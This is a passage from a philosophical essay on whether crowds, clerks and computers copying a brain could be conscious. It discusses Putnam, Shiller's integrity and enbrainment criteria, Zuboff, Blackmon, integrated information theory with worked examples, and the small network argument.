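Putnam set one such requirement in the 1967 article in which he proposed that pain is a functional state. He stipulated that nothing that feels pain can be divided into parts that have the organisation required for pain, so that a swarm of bees would not itself count as feeling pain.

Block shows that the ban is hard to word. If it applies only when every part has the organisation of a feeling creature, it does not cover the crowd, because the crowd's robot body feels nothing. If one such part is enough, it covers pregnant women and anyone with a parasite that can feel. The best version he finds bans only parts that have this organisation and also play a crucial role in giving the whole system its organisation. This version excludes both the crowd and the clerk's system.

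His traveller who comes to be made of tiny inhabited spaceships is a counterexample to this last version. The ban applies to her because all her chemistry now depends on the ships' crews. But her synapses work exactly as before, and as far as anyone knows, a change that doesn't alter the electrochemistry of the synapses doesn't affect the mind.

As Block points out, neurophysiologists would find nothing unusual about her, whereas neurophysiology doesn't describe things like the crowd. A defender of Putnam could therefore limit the ban to conscious parts that do the work of neurons or larger units. But if conscious parts are acceptable when they do the work of electrons, their consciousness alone can't disqualify them when they do the work of neurons. The ban also has a strange consequence for the crowd. If sorting machines replaced its members one by one, the same letters would go to the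 same addresses, but a functionalist who accepted the ban would have to say that the toothache began when the last person was replaced. Integrated information theory also rules out overlapping conscious systems, but it does so on the basis of its own principles. A functionalist who adds the ban as a stipulation has no clear reason for it except to exclude swarms and crowds.

### What Shiller asks of the parts

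Perhaps a swarm isn't a single sufferer because it is too loosely assembled, whatever the individual bees feel. Shiller (2023) applies this kind of worry to a system's working parts in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*. In one of his examples, shelves along an enormous wall hold frozen human brains, one for every state a brain can be in. A computer receives data about sights and sounds, finds the brain whose state would come next, and moves an arrow to it. Nothing ever happens inside any of the frozen brains, but "the brain under the arrow" goes through the same states as a living brain, and would have gone through others if the data had been different.

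Shiller thinks functionalists should deny that this system properly has a brain's organisation. He says it lacks integrity, which requires the material that determines a part's state to form a coherent unit independently of the role the part plays. He describes several ways a system can fail to meet this requirement.

Shiller uses the term "material complexity" for a very roundabout relation between a system's material and the roles it fills. He illustrates this with an army and a multinational company. You can tell a good deal about an army by counting its soldiers and supplies and seeing where they are, but a company's condition depends on debts, contracts and expectations recorded in many filing cabinets and minds. Shiller thinks a brain is more like the army, since a scanner can pick up some of its activity. A computer is more like the company, because nobody can tell what the contents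 of its memory represent without tracing how the program uses them.

The crowd resembles the army. You can tell whether a particular neuron is firing today by seeing whether one person goes out with a bundle of letters. If the people who play neighbouring neurons live in the same district, you could follow the activity from the air by counting post vans. How easily you can follow the clerk's version depends on his bookkeeping. A ledger with one labelled page for each neuron is easy to read. But he might save paper by writing each number on any free scrap and keeping a separate list of which scrap belongs to which neuron. The sums would come out the same, but the relation between paper and neurons would be as indirect as in a computer's memory.

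Even without the clerk, there would be a good reason to prefer simple relations, because requiring them rules out the extremely contrived labels that made a warming rock count as a computer. But it is harder to believe that experience depends on simplicity when the right parts already affect one another in the right ways. In discussing a related requirement, that a system's states be orderly, Shiller suggests that encrypting the pain-processing parts of a simulated brain might make it less likely to feel pain. By that reasoning, the clerk might make the toothache less likely to be felt by writing some of his pages in code. Simplicity also comes in degrees, and there is no obvious point at which a ledger becomes too complicated for experience. Shiller accepts that functionalism may leave consciousness without a sharp boundary.

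The clerk does worst on causal integration, which requires that a part's own material cause what the part does. A neuron releases chemicals that act on its neighbours. A number in a computer's memory does nothing until a processor fetches it, changes it and stores the result. Each member of the crowd does the work of their own neuron by counting letters and posting more, but the clerk's pages do nothing on their own. Shiller has an example much like the ledger, in which a publisher brings out an atlas of the same brain every year, showing the state of every neuron. To prepare each edition, the editors work out from the previous one, page by page, what the new one should show. Successive atlases go through the states of a working brain, but no page acts on another without an editor.

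A defender of the clerk might say that the working part for each neuron is its page together with the clerk. But then every part would contain the same clerk, which breaks another rule Shiller discusses, that different parts shouldn't share material.

Even apart from the clerk example, there is more reason to require causal integration than simplicity. Functionalists identify pain by its causes and effects, so they naturally expect whatever plays the role of pain to do some of the causing. But this doesn't rule out the clerk's system, because the numbers on his pages affect what he writes next. Neurons also need help, from the blood supply and other cells. A page does far less unaided than a neuron does, but nobody has shown how much a part must do unaided before the whole can feel anything.

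Shiller's continuity requirement is that each part keep the same material over time, or at least replace it only gradually, as neurons do. A member of the crowd who served for fifty years would take part in about eighteen seconds of brain activity. The crowd therefore meets the requirement for a brief experience but not for an hour-long one, during which each post would pass to a new person about 200 times. The clerk could keep using the same ledger by rubbing out old numbers, but he wouldn't live long enough to meet the requirement himself. Even at the low estimate, a single second of brain activity would need about 6,000 successive clerks, each working for fifty years without sleep.

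Shiller uses a thought experiment to support both continuity and causal integration. A machine takes in a frozen brain, dismantles it, and builds a new brain from fresh atoms, frozen in the state the old one would have reached a moment later. The new brain then becomes the machine's next input. Shiller's intuition is that the series of brains would feel nothing, though he claims only that this is plausible even if functionalism is true.

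But the neurons in the frozen brains never act on one another, which may be why the series seems to feel nothing. A fairer test of continuity would keep the parts working and change only their material. If the crowd's members swapped posts every night, each taking over a stranger's rulebook and running total, the same letters would go to the same addresses the next morning, and it is hard to see why any toothache the system had would stop. Block's traveller also seems to go on feeling pain while inhabited ships replace nearly all her matter. So the fact that a continuity requirement would exclude computers or clerks is a poor reason to think that experience needs continuity, though continuity may matter to whether the same subject lasts from day to day.

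Shiller thinks integrity alone makes a somewhat weak case for each requirement, and he says he is ambivalent about how much most of them matter. People can't find out whether they matter by looking inward, because human brains more or less meet all the requirements he takes seriously. Asking a system that fails one of them wouldn't help either, for the same reason that the crowd's complaints of pain can't show whether it feels any.

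### Enbrainment

In *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, Shiller (2026) combines several of these ideas by calling a system enbrained to the degree that dedicated pieces of hardware carry out the major parts of its algorithm. Each piece has to keep the same job from moment to moment, not do many very different jobs, and work only for this system throughout the system's life. A chip built for mining Bitcoin is highly enbrained because it has a separate circuit for each step of one calculation. A public service that turns radio noise into random numbers is less enbrained because its hardware, though it only ever does one job, serves lotteries, game designers and many other unrelated users.

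| | Brain | Crowd | Single clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does each piece keep the same job? | Largely. One region of the visual cortex handles edges and their orientation for years. | Yes, until a member hands over to a successor. | The pages may, but the clerk moves from one neuron to the next. |
| Does each piece have a narrow range of jobs? | To some extent. The cingulate cortex seems to have a role in emotion, memory and attention. | Yes. Each member plays one neuron. | No. The clerk does all the calculations. |
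| Does each piece work only for this system? | Yes. | Only if the members have no other occupation. | Only if the clerk has no other occupation. |

The crowd can be about as enbrained as the brain it copies, because a different person does the work of each neuron. The clerk's system is enbrained only in how its files are arranged, because he handles one task after another, as a computer's processor does with the same few circuits.

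The condition in the last row is hard to connect with experience. Shiller says that a brain whose idle parts did unrelated work would be less enbrained, and he imagines a scheme that borrows the neurons of sleeping volunteers for an outside calculation. An average member of the crowd goes years between posting letters, which leaves plenty of time for other work. That work would not change any of the letters, and nobody would expect it to ease the crowd's toothache.

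Shiller offers reasons why being enbrained might matter for consciousness, without claiming that it is required. One of these reasons depends on where a functionalist starts. A systems-first functionalist begins with things that already hold together, such as animals, and asks which of them have the right organisation. A patterns-first functionalist looks for the organisation anywhere and treats whatever objects exhibit it as one system for that reason. If you start with systems, you will probably want each working part to exist independently of its role, as a person or a neuron does. A neuron that exists only as scattered scraps and a list connecting them is a much worse candidate. Shiller says that most computational functionalists start with patterns, though he suspects this is partly because they have thought too little about such differences. Much of the disagreement about integrity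 depends on this choice, and the examples of the crowd and the clerk can't settle it, because people who start in different places will judge them differently.

Another of Shiller's reasons comes from theories of personal identity. Barry Dainton and Tim Bayne hold that a person exists for as long as their capacity for consciousness does, and they take such capacities to belong to objects. If the hardware behind the capacity changes from moment to moment, it becomes unclear which object has the capacity and whether one person survives. Philosophers arrived at this reason for requiring continuity without considering clerks or computers. But it concerns who has an experience over time, and a system that failed the requirement might still contain a long succession of brief subjects, each having an experience.

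### Parts with a purpose

Piccinini's mechanistic account offers another way to decide which parts count. It requires a computing mechanism to follow rules that don't depend on what its parts are made of. As Shiller explains the account, following those rules must also be what the mechanism is for. A heart is for pumping blood because pumping blood kept our ancestors alive, and a hammer is for driving nails because people make hammers to do that. A rock's changes of temperature aren't for anything, so a rock isn't computing, no matter how someone labels it.

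The crowd passes this test because its organisers gave each member the job of playing a neuron. The clerk's system also passes, because the ledger's job is to store values and the clerk's is to update them, like the memory and processor in a computer. On Piccinini's account, then, a part can have a genuine role without having dedicated hardware or doing all its own work.

Requiring a system to have a purpose makes sense in a theory of computation, because it explains why people count calculators as computers and not rocks. The requirement is less convincing as a condition on experience. An exact copy of a laptop that formed by chance in empty space would have no purpose, so perhaps it wouldn't be computing. Shiller can accept that computation depends on context in this way, but thinks it makes less sense for consciousness to do so. If an exact copy of a brain in pain formed in the same way,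 it would be very hard to believe that it felt nothing just because it had formed by chance.

In *Implementing artificial consciousness*, Dung and Kersten think that several recent proposals for stricter conditions confuse intuitions about carrying out a computation with intuitions about consciousness. In their view, the mechanistic account can explain several of the intuitions behind those proposals and still allow for conscious machines.

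When the clerk adds up a shop's accounts, nobody doubts that he has found the total, even though the pages are passive and he does all the work. If he can carry out a brain's computation in the same way, then computing doesn't require the working parts to hold together physically. Anyone who thinks feeling does require this needs a separate reason why feeling should require more than arithmetic does. Wanting to exclude the clerk isn't such a reason, but the functionalist's interest in causes provides part of one.

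### Brains in pieces

These requirements do not include physical closeness between the parts. Zuboff's 1981 work of fiction, *The Story of a Brain*, explores whether closeness matters. A young man's body is rotting away, so his scientist friends keep his brain in a bath and stimulate it with the patterns of firing that pleasant experiences would produce. One night a drunken watchman falls into the bath and splits the brain in two. The friends plan to connect the halves with wires, but one of them, Cassander, asks whether closeness might be essential to the experience rather than just usual. The others answer that the halves couldn't know what connected them, and that if the halves had a mouth, it would report the same fun.

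Then someone notices that both wires and radio would delay the signals slightly. So the friends decide to fit each half with a device that plays, on schedule, the impulses the other half would have sent. Since the halves no longer affect each other, the friends see no need to run them on the same day. A thousand years later, billions of people each tend a single neuron in its own bath and fire it according to a program.

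Eventually a man called Spoilar argues that if distance, causal connection and timing are all irrelevant, one neuron of each type, firing once, would be enough for every possible experience. Another man of the same name realises that the neurons in the operators' own heads already fire in all the required ways. His own beliefs, including his belief in brains, might then come from scattered firings like these, and he would have no reason to trust the physiology that led him to this conclusion. He decides that physiology undermines itself unless Cassander was at least partly right.

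The letter-passing crowd looks much like Zuboff's billions, but it corresponds to a much earlier stage of the story, when the friends were discussing wires. Its members are far apart, but each letter still goes out because of letters that came in. The daily post also removes the delay that misled the friends, since a letter to the next street and a letter across the continent can both arrive before the next count. The question "how would the neurons know?" is a good reply to a worry about distance, because distance alone doesn't change what one part does to another. But it can't be a general test of what matters, because a neuron also responds the same way to a real signal and a scripted one, and the friends reached their absurd conclusion by asking the same question about scripted signals.

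Blackmon (2010), in *Minds and Material Composition*, adds that a brain is already a scattered object, like anything made of molecules. He imagines moving one neuron a few inches outside the skull, and then miles away, while circuits carry its signals. Stores of the right chemicals at each end replace those that used to cross the synapses, and fast cables make up for the distance. Someone who thinks this would end the person's experience has to explain how large a gap is too large, and why.

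Contiguity is the closest thing in Shiller's list to a rule about physical proximity. It requires the material of each part to be connected. One person playing one neuron satisfies it, but if the relevant part is everything that deals with vision, the crowd's version fails because it consists of a huge number of separate people. Shiller warns that a human brain might fail too, since its circuits may run through several regions. It is hard to find a reason for requiring contiguity other than to exclude the crowd.

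Blackmon then cuts all the connections between neurons and has a computer fire each one at the right moment, so that they affect one another no more than the bulbs on a theatre sign do. If the pattern of firing is enough for experience, this brain is conscious even when its neurons are spread from Mars to Venus. Any collection of neurons in different people's heads that happens to fire in the right pattern is conscious too, and many such collections would overlap. If instead the activity has to spread from neuron to neuron, experience depends on where the signals came from, although their source makes no difference to the neurons. Suppose the computer controls an intact brain in this way, then stops at the same instant that the neurons resume signalling to one another. On this second view, the person would suddenly become conscious without any neuron behaving differently, which Blackmon says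 looks like "nothing but magic".

The charge of magic seems too strong, though his example is uncomfortable. Two people reading from scripts that happen to fit together can each make exactly the sounds they would make in a conversation, but only in a conversation do they respond to each other. That difference is a relation between the speakers, and relations between a system's parts are facts about the system. Blackmon tentatively suggests something similar, that a mind belongs to the neurons together with whatever carries the signals between them, or perhaps to the signals alone. If he is right about the combination, whatever has the crowd's toothache includes the letters in the post as well as the people. It could include the letters whether the people lived on one street or on different continents, but not if their rulebooks fixed in advance which letters to post, regardless of which letters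 they received.

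## What does integrated information theory say about people exchanging letters?

If a mind belongs to a set of parts and the signals that pass between them, something has to determine which parts belong to the set. Functionalists mostly leave that choice to whoever describes the system. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues have developed since the early 2000s, has a rule for it. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* points out that the theory specifies how to divide up the world before measuring how much consciousness a system has. For people exchanging letters, this means comparing the group with every set of parts that overlaps it, including its members' own brains.

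### From experience to physical requirements

Tononi starts with experience and asks what any physical basis for it would have to be like, whereas most scientific work on consciousness starts with the brain and asks how it could produce experience. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) sets out the current version of the theory, and *Integrated Information Theory* (Tononi and Boly, 2025) restates its principles. Tononi and his colleagues take it as certain that experience exists, then list five properties that they think every conceivable experience has. For example, someone who wakes up and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body sees a single scene, with its left and right sides together and nothing from behind their head. Each property has a physical counterpart, which the theory states in terms of cause–effect power, the ability to undergo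 changes and to cause them.

| Every experience… | So its physical basis must… | For people exchanging letters, this means… |
|---|---|---|
| exists | have cause–effect power | letters change what people do, and what they do changes the letters |
| exists for itself | have that power over itself | only the members' effects on one another count |
| is specific | single out a particular earlier state and a particular later one | today's letters make some pattern of letters yesterday, and another tomorrow, more likely than chance would |
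| is a single whole | do this as a whole | the group loses something however we divide it |
| has definite borders | consist of one definite set of parts | the group scores higher than any set that overlaps it |
| has a structure | contain smaller sets with causes and effects of their own | one member, or a few members together, can also make a difference within the group |

Albantakis and colleagues claim that these requirements are jointly necessary and sufficient for consciousness. They rule out any further physical requirement because they think no further property belongs to every conceivable experience. People can have experiences without emotion or a sense of self, for instance. But a physical requirement need not correspond to a feature of experience. Every experience might depend on living cells, even if nothing in the experience shows it. They describe the step from experience to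 physics as an inference to a good explanation, not a proof. The claim of sufficiency seems to me the least secure part of that inference.

Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, also objects to one of the starting points. Tononi holds that an experience is conscious because it rules out a vast number of alternatives. Cerullo agrees that each experience differs from every other, but he sees no reason to think that ruling out alternatives makes it conscious. Even if it did, he argues, integrated information would at most be necessary for consciousness.

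### Two people who repeat each other's letters

Once the outsider stops writing to Ben, Ann and Ben each repeat the digit the other had the day before. If Ann has a 0 today and Ben has a 1, then tomorrow Ann will certainly have a 1 and Ben a 0.

To find out how much the pair depends on Ben's letters to Ann, replace that postal route with a coin toss. Ben still copies Ann correctly, but Ann now gets her digit right only half the time, so the probability of the correct next state falls from 1 to 1/2. The theory measures the loss with this formula:

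loss = p × log₂(p / q)

Here p is the probability that the intact system enters the state in question, and q is the same probability after the cut. With p = 1 and q = 1/2, the loss is log₂(2), or 1 bit.

The p in front of the logarithm lowers the score of unreliable systems. Suppose Ann and Ben each make a mistake one day in ten. The intact pair then reaches the expected state with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the cut pair with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the loss is only about 0.69.

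Now suppose that letters go only from Ann to Ben. Ben copies Ann's digit, and Ann keeps the one she has. Cutting the route from Ben to Ann changes nothing because no letters travel along it, so the loss is zero and the pair isn't integrated. Under the theory, each part of a conscious system has to both affect the rest and respond to it.

The full calculation tries every way of dividing the system, cutting routes in one direction or both. It also runs backwards, measuring how strongly the present state points to a particular earlier state, and keeps the smaller of the forward and backward results. It then looks for the system's weakest link, which *System Integrated Information* (2022) defines as the cut that loses the smallest share of what such a cut could possibly lose. The final score is the actual amount lost at that cut, rather than the share.

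Comparing shares rather than absolute losses matters when a system has an obvious dividing line. If two towns each have a busy internal post and only a few people write from one to the other, the weakest link should run between the towns. A search for the smallest absolute loss might separate one resident who writes few letters from everyone else.

For Ann and Ben, cutting one route loses 1 bit out of a possible 1, and cutting both loses 2 bits out of a possible 2. These proportions are equal, and the theory breaks ties in favour of the larger loss, so the pair's full score is 2 bits. *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (Griffith, 2026) reports the same figure for two units that copy each other. It gives only the backward-looking half of the calculation, but the two halves are equal for this pair. It reports 0 when one unit copies the other, which keeps its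 own state.

Tononi and his colleagues write this score as φₛ. In earlier versions of the theory, a single quantity, Φ, determined both which systems were conscious and how conscious they were. In the current version, φₛ determines which systems are conscious and Φ determines how conscious they are. To calculate Φ, you find every subset of the system with causes and effects that don't reduce to those of its parts, find where those causes and effects overlap, and add up the integrated information of all the subsets and overlaps. According to the theory, the pattern formed by these subsets and overlaps is identical to the experience, so a toothache would differ from the taste of coffee because their patterns differ.

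### A score that changes with the formula

Supporters of integrated information theory have not settled on a formula that gives a fixed score to two people who just repeat each other. Griffith lists the pair's score as 2 on measures from 2008, 2014 and 2023, but 0 on one from 2025. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025) introduced the newest measure in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*. They argue that a conscious system must both have a range of possible states available to it and make one of them more likely. According to Griffith, their measure gives every deterministic system a score of zero by design, and he sees no theoretical reason to deny that such systems are conscious.

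On this measure, Ann and Ben could form a conscious pair only if they sometimes made mistakes. The letter-passing crowd would likewise score zero if its members followed their rulebooks perfectly and no letter ever went astray. Its builders would therefore have to add some randomness, perhaps by giving everyone dice. This wouldn't make the crowd a worse copy of a brain, since neurons are noisy too.

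Griffith also has a more basic objection to counting the pair, which is that Ann and Ben each respond to a single source, so nothing Ann knows is ever combined with anything Ben knows. He imagines a brain with two identical hemispheres that only copy their states back and forth, and doubts that it would have a single experience. He proposes measuring synergy instead, which is the information that several sources provide jointly and none provides alone. The copying pair scores zero on the backward-looking part of his closest substitute for the theory's measure. The crowd is more likely to score well because its members add up letters from many senders, though that alone doesn't guarantee a high score.

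### Why a conversation has no mind of its own

Many overlapping sets of parts can have a positive score, but the theory counts only the set with the highest score as conscious. It calls this set a complex. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate this with three noisy units, A, B and C. In the state they examine, A alone scores 0.06, A and B together score 0.17, and all three score 0.13. A and B therefore form a complex. According to the theory, neither A alone nor the trio has its own experience, even though both have positive scores.

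Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, apply the rule to two people talking. Part of each person's brain forms a complex with a very high score. The two brains affect each other during the conversation, so they also form a larger integrated system, but it scores far lower than either brain. The rule therefore implies two experiences and none for the pair. Tononi and Koch think the same is true of the more than 300 million citizens of the United States. In their small simulated example, five groups of units each score 0.19 and the network containing all five scores 0.03, so the theory implies five tiny experiences and none for the whole.

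People who write letters affect each other even less than people who talk, so they don't form a complex either. Tononi and Boly classify groups and objects like this as extrinsic entities, which are highly integrated but don't have the maximum score. They suggest tables and planets as examples. In their account, such things exist for whoever observes or uses them but have no experience of their own.

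A joint system could in principle score higher than the people in it. Tononi and Koch imagine a device that connects two brains directly and gradually strengthens the connection. At first, each person has their own experience. Once the joint system's score exceeds each person's score, a single larger mind replaces the two. Gradually weakening the roughly 200 million fibres between the two halves of one brain should have the reverse effect. At some point, a tiny further reduction would split one mind into two, as Tononi and Koch think happens when surgeons cut those fibres.

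### The internet and the crowd

Under the theory, whether a large network is conscious depends on what counts as a unit. In a note on whether the internet could be conscious, Tononi and Koch first treat each connected computer as a single unit and ignore what happens inside it. Suppose each computer signals whether it is on or off, and the number of "on" signals it receives affects how likely it is to be on. They say somebody could in principle arrange these computers into a complex with a high score, although the internet doesn't work like that. But if the transistors are the real units, they probably don't form a large complex even within one computer, let alone across many.

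The letter-passing crowd is almost the same arrangement, with people in place of computers and letters in place of signals. Under the theory, the right units are the ones at whichever grain of description, from atoms to whole people and from microseconds to days, gives the resulting system its highest score. Tononi and Koch expect that the right units in a brain are neurons, or small groups of them, over about a tenth of a second. At the crowd's pace of one day per millisecond, a tenth of a second of brain activity takes 100 days.

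Slowness doesn't lower the score. The calculation uses only the probabilities of a system moving from one state to another, and Albantakis and colleagues give no additional role to the physical properties of the parts. If each member of the crowd counts as one unit and the crowd matches the probabilities of the brain it copies, it has exactly the same score as that brain.

Tononi and Koch note that 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which seems to contribute nothing to experience, so the crowd's complex could include at most about 17 billion people. To be conscious, the crowd would still need more integrated information than any of those people's brains, which are roughly the same kind as the brain it copies. A crowd that copied an average brain would therefore not be conscious, but one that copied an exceptionally integrated brain might be. The people in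 its complex would then lose their separate experiences while continuing to count and post letters.

It is also doubtful whether a member can count as one unit. Albantakis and colleagues require a unit to be more integrated than any of its parts. But according to the theory, the most integrated part of a person is some portion of the cortex, and adding the arms and legs lowers the score. If the unit is instead that portion of cortex alone, the hands that write the letters lie outside the system. The theory treats everything outside the system as fixed background, so it's unclear how the members could affect one another.

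The theory therefore probably implies that the crowd isn't conscious, mainly because its members are. If simple sorting machines with negligible integrated information replaced the people, the system might become conscious even though the letters stayed the same. Putnam's ban on conscious parts has the same odd result, but integrated information theory derives it from a calculation instead of stipulating it.

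According to the theory, members who post nothing would also contribute to a conscious crowd's experience. Tononi and Koch argue that a silent neuron contributes to experience because its silence makes some earlier and later states of the brain less likely. A neuron disabled by a drug would contribute nothing, even if it would have stayed silent without the drug. Similarly, blocking one member's letterbox could change what a conscious crowd felt, even on a day when she had nothing to post. The theory is therefore incompatible with Maudlin's assumption that two systems with the same physical activity must have the same experience.

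### Does having one experience rule out a larger one?

Cerullo considers the exclusion rule ad hoc. He cites Schwitzgebel, who sees the rule as a way to avoid saying that the United States is conscious and thinks it creates its own problems. In Schwitzgebel's example, as Cerullo presents it, a tiny organism becomes incorporated into someone's brain, and the person immediately loses consciousness because the brain and the organism together form a larger conscious system. The theory doesn't quite imply this, since a larger system doesn't automatically exclude the smaller ones inside it. In the three-unit network, adding C lowered the score. If the organism did raise the brain's score slightly, the new complex would presumably have almost the same experience as the old one.

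His other complaint is stronger. He asks how we could know whether we were part of another conscious entity. Suppose the crowd's score rises above its members' scores one afternoon. The members' neurons keep working as before, so they still chat with their neighbours and later remember an ordinary day. According to the theory, none of them experienced any of it. No report by a member, then or later, could show whether this had happened.

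Tononi and Koch also argue for exclusion on grounds of simplicity. If a neuron's effects already contribute to one system's experience, they think that counting them again in a larger system would add entities unnecessarily. Without the exclusion rule, a pair of people talking would have a faint experience of its own in addition to theirs, and so would an enormous number of other overlapping groups. The preference for simplicity is reasonable, but integrated information theory also bases exclusion on experience itself, and that argument is weak. My visual field has borders, and I have one experience at a time, but everything would seem the same to me if my experience were also part of a larger one that I knew nothing about.

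### Computers and the single clerk

According to integrated information theory, a computer that perfectly simulates a brain would not have the brain's experience. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) compare pairs of very small systems made of on–off units. In each pair, one system is a basic stored-program computer that simulates the other with full functional equivalence. They show that the two systems can still differ in experience, whatever the function of the simulated system. They conclude that a digital computer could simulate our behaviour, and possibly even our neurons, without having our experience.

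Tononi and Koch explain this by the computer's hardware, in which each transistor connects to only a few others. They say the transistors probably form a great many tiny complexes with very low scores. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) adds that this is true whatever software the computer runs. A program can represent a neuron that affects thousands of others, but no single component of the computer affects thousands of others in that way.

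Tononi and Koch also say that a simulated star doesn't bend space around the computer. This comparison has the same weakness as the ones with simulated storms and sugar. The analysis of the hardware doesn't depend on the comparison, but does depend on the theory being right about which causal facts matter. The theory also doesn't require living tissue. *What we are is more than what we do* accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious, provided it met all the theory's requirements.

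The single clerk is in the same position as the computer. Tononi and Koch point out that a Turing machine, in which a moving head reads and writes symbols on a very long tape, can mimic any digital computer. They say the cause–effect power in such a machine belongs to the head, which follows one of a few instructions at a time. The clerk is the head and his ledger is the tape. His brain forms a complex, but his pages don't affect one another, and adding them to his brain would lower the score. He has his own experiences, but the toothache he is calculating doesn't exist. Someone who wanted to exclude the clerk's system because its parts do too little on their own could find a principled reason here, if they accepted the rest of the theory.

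A researcher could also calculate Φ with pen and paper. *Integrated information theory* (2026), a review of the theory, stresses that such calculations are tools for estimating quantities related to a system's experience, and that the theory doesn't treat consciousness as an algorithm.

This verdict raises again the problem of Joe, Chalmers's patient with half his neurons replaced. Cerullo imagines tiny robots that replace a person's neurons but send all the calculations by radio to a conventional computer running a program without loops. The theory implies that experience disappears during the replacement, although the person's behaviour never changes. If each robot did its own calculations instead, the experience could continue. Tononi and his colleagues have to accept that someone like Joe could exist, or explain why he would stop believing that he saw bright red.

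### Copies in which nobody writes back

A system can also behave like a conscious one without any loops in its connections. Tononi and Koch point out that, for a limited number of steps, a network in which signals run only forwards can approximate the outputs of any looped network, though it usually needs many more units. They show a small looped network with a Φ of 0.76 and a forward-only network that gives the same responses but has a Φ of zero. By the same method, somebody could build a system that behaved like a human being for a while but, according to the theory, experienced nothing.

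The version of Ann and Ben in which new people take over every day is a network of this kind, since nobody in it ever receives a reply. Copying one second of a brain's activity this way would take a new set of 86 billion people for each of the thousand rounds, or 86 trillion people in all. This crowd's robot would complain of toothache just as the original crowd's did. But the later members never affect the earlier ones, so this crowd would score zero, however high the original scored.

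In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues turned this into an objection called the unfolding argument. Scientists test theories of consciousness mainly by comparing them with what people report. The looped network and its unfolded copy give the same reports, so no report can show that one is conscious and the other isn't. Doerig and colleagues concluded that integrated information theory, and any other theory that ties consciousness to a system's causal structure, is either false or outside science.

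Supporters deny the argument's premise that behaviour settles what a system experiences. *What we are is more than what we do* describes consciousness as a matter of "being" and not "doing". Tononi and Koch propose testing the theory first on oneself and other healthy people, where reports are most trustworthy. You could check, for example, whether the brain's integration collapses under anaesthesia and returns in dreams. If the theory keeps succeeding, they would extend it to brain-damaged patients, other animals and machines, as physicists extended general relativity to black holes before anyone had observed one.

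This is a good answer to the charge that the theory is unscientific, because we can learn about human brains even if an unfolded copy would give the same reports. But every human brain we can test has loops, living cells and a great deal of integrated information all at once, so experiments on them can't show that an unfolded crowd feels nothing.

### What brain experiments can test

Nobody can calculate Φ for a whole brain, so researchers test predictions about what a conscious brain should do. In studies that Tononi and Koch describe, researchers applied a magnetic pulse to people's heads and recorded the brain's electrical response. In conscious people, the response spread widely and varied from place to place. During deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in some brain-damaged patients, it either stayed local or spread in a uniform pattern. The researchers used an index of how hard the response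 was to compress. It was high in every conscious person tested by then and clearly lower in each condition where people had lost consciousness. The theory inspired this index, but the index doesn't measure Φ. It may help doctors assess patients who cannot respond.

In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of integrated information theory against a rival, global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to the broadcasting of information across the brain. The consortium had worked with supporters of both theories, and recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at pictures. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay active, and synchronised with one another, for as long as a picture was visible. The researchers found the lasting activity but not the lasting synchronisation. An important prediction of global workspace theory also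 failed. These results bear on where and when experience arises in a human brain, but they do not test the exclusion rule or the claim that integration is sufficient.

Cerullo shows how little such findings can settle by inventing a deliberately trivial theory, on which consciousness depends on how much information travels in loops, an amount he calls Omicron. Like Tononi's theory, it implies that cutting the fibres between the hemispheres produces two minds, and that the cerebellum, which has few internal loops, contributes nothing to experience. But as he describes it, his theory has no exclusion rule, so a group of people who answer one another's letters would have some Omicron and therefore some consciousness, whereas under Tononi's theory the group would have none.

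An experiment on silent neurons would more directly test what separates Tononi's theory from many others. If disabling neurons that were already silent changed someone's experience without changing activity in the rest of the brain, that would be strong evidence that experience depends on what a system's parts could do as well as on what they are doing. But reporting the change would itself require different brain activity, so researchers would need to separate the change in experience from the brain's later responses to it.

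## How simple could a conscious system be?

According to most published versions of integrated information theory, two devices that did nothing except repeat each other's last signal would share an experience. Other theories have similar consequences, though their supporters don't always say so. In *Consciousness & the small network argument*, Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) generalize from such cases, arguing that for every model of consciousness current at the time, there is a very small network of neurons that has all the features the model describes but isn't conscious. If they are right, those features are not sufficient for consciousness.

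### Fewer than ten neurons

| Proposed basis of consciousness | A very small network that has it | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Two neurons, each connected to the other | 2 |
| Linking perception to action | A thermostat, in which a temperature sensor controls a heater switch | 2 |
| Firing in synchrony | Three connected neurons that fire together | 3 |
| Competition that settles into a stable state | Three competing neurons, three that feed them, and one that controls how vigilant the network is | 7 |
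| Complexity | Three clusters of three neurons, with weak links between the clusters | 9 |

The last example targets a measure of complexity that Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed in 1998, before integrated information theory. Herzog and colleagues let each neuron in a cluster of three have many possible states, each written as a string of binary digits. The neurons agree on the first digit by majority vote, which takes 100 milliseconds. The second vote takes 50 milliseconds, the third 25, and so on, so they can agree on any number of digits in under 200 milliseconds. No real neuron could keep halving its voting time, but the example shows that the measure itself sets no minimum size.

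Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness*, turned the argument into a requirement. Anyone who proposes a theory should say whether it counts small networks as conscious and, if it doesn't, what those networks lack. They assessed thirteen theories against this requirement and three others, one of which is that a theorist should say which systems are conscious besides awake human beings. Some theorists tie consciousness to loops between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. They can exclude small networks, which have no thalamus, but they can't say whether an animal without one feels anything. Doerig and colleagues suspect that theorists usually meet one of these two requirements at the expense of the other. Anyone can build a small version of a precisely described mechanism, while a vague description doesn't settle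 which other systems have the mechanism.

### Five people and a workspace

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1988, shows how the argument works in detail. According to the theory, specialised processes called modules handle vision, memory, movement and other tasks at the same time, mostly without our awareness. The modules compete to get information into a shared workspace, which can hold only a little at once. The workspace then broadcasts the winning information back to the modules, and that information is conscious while it is in the workspace.

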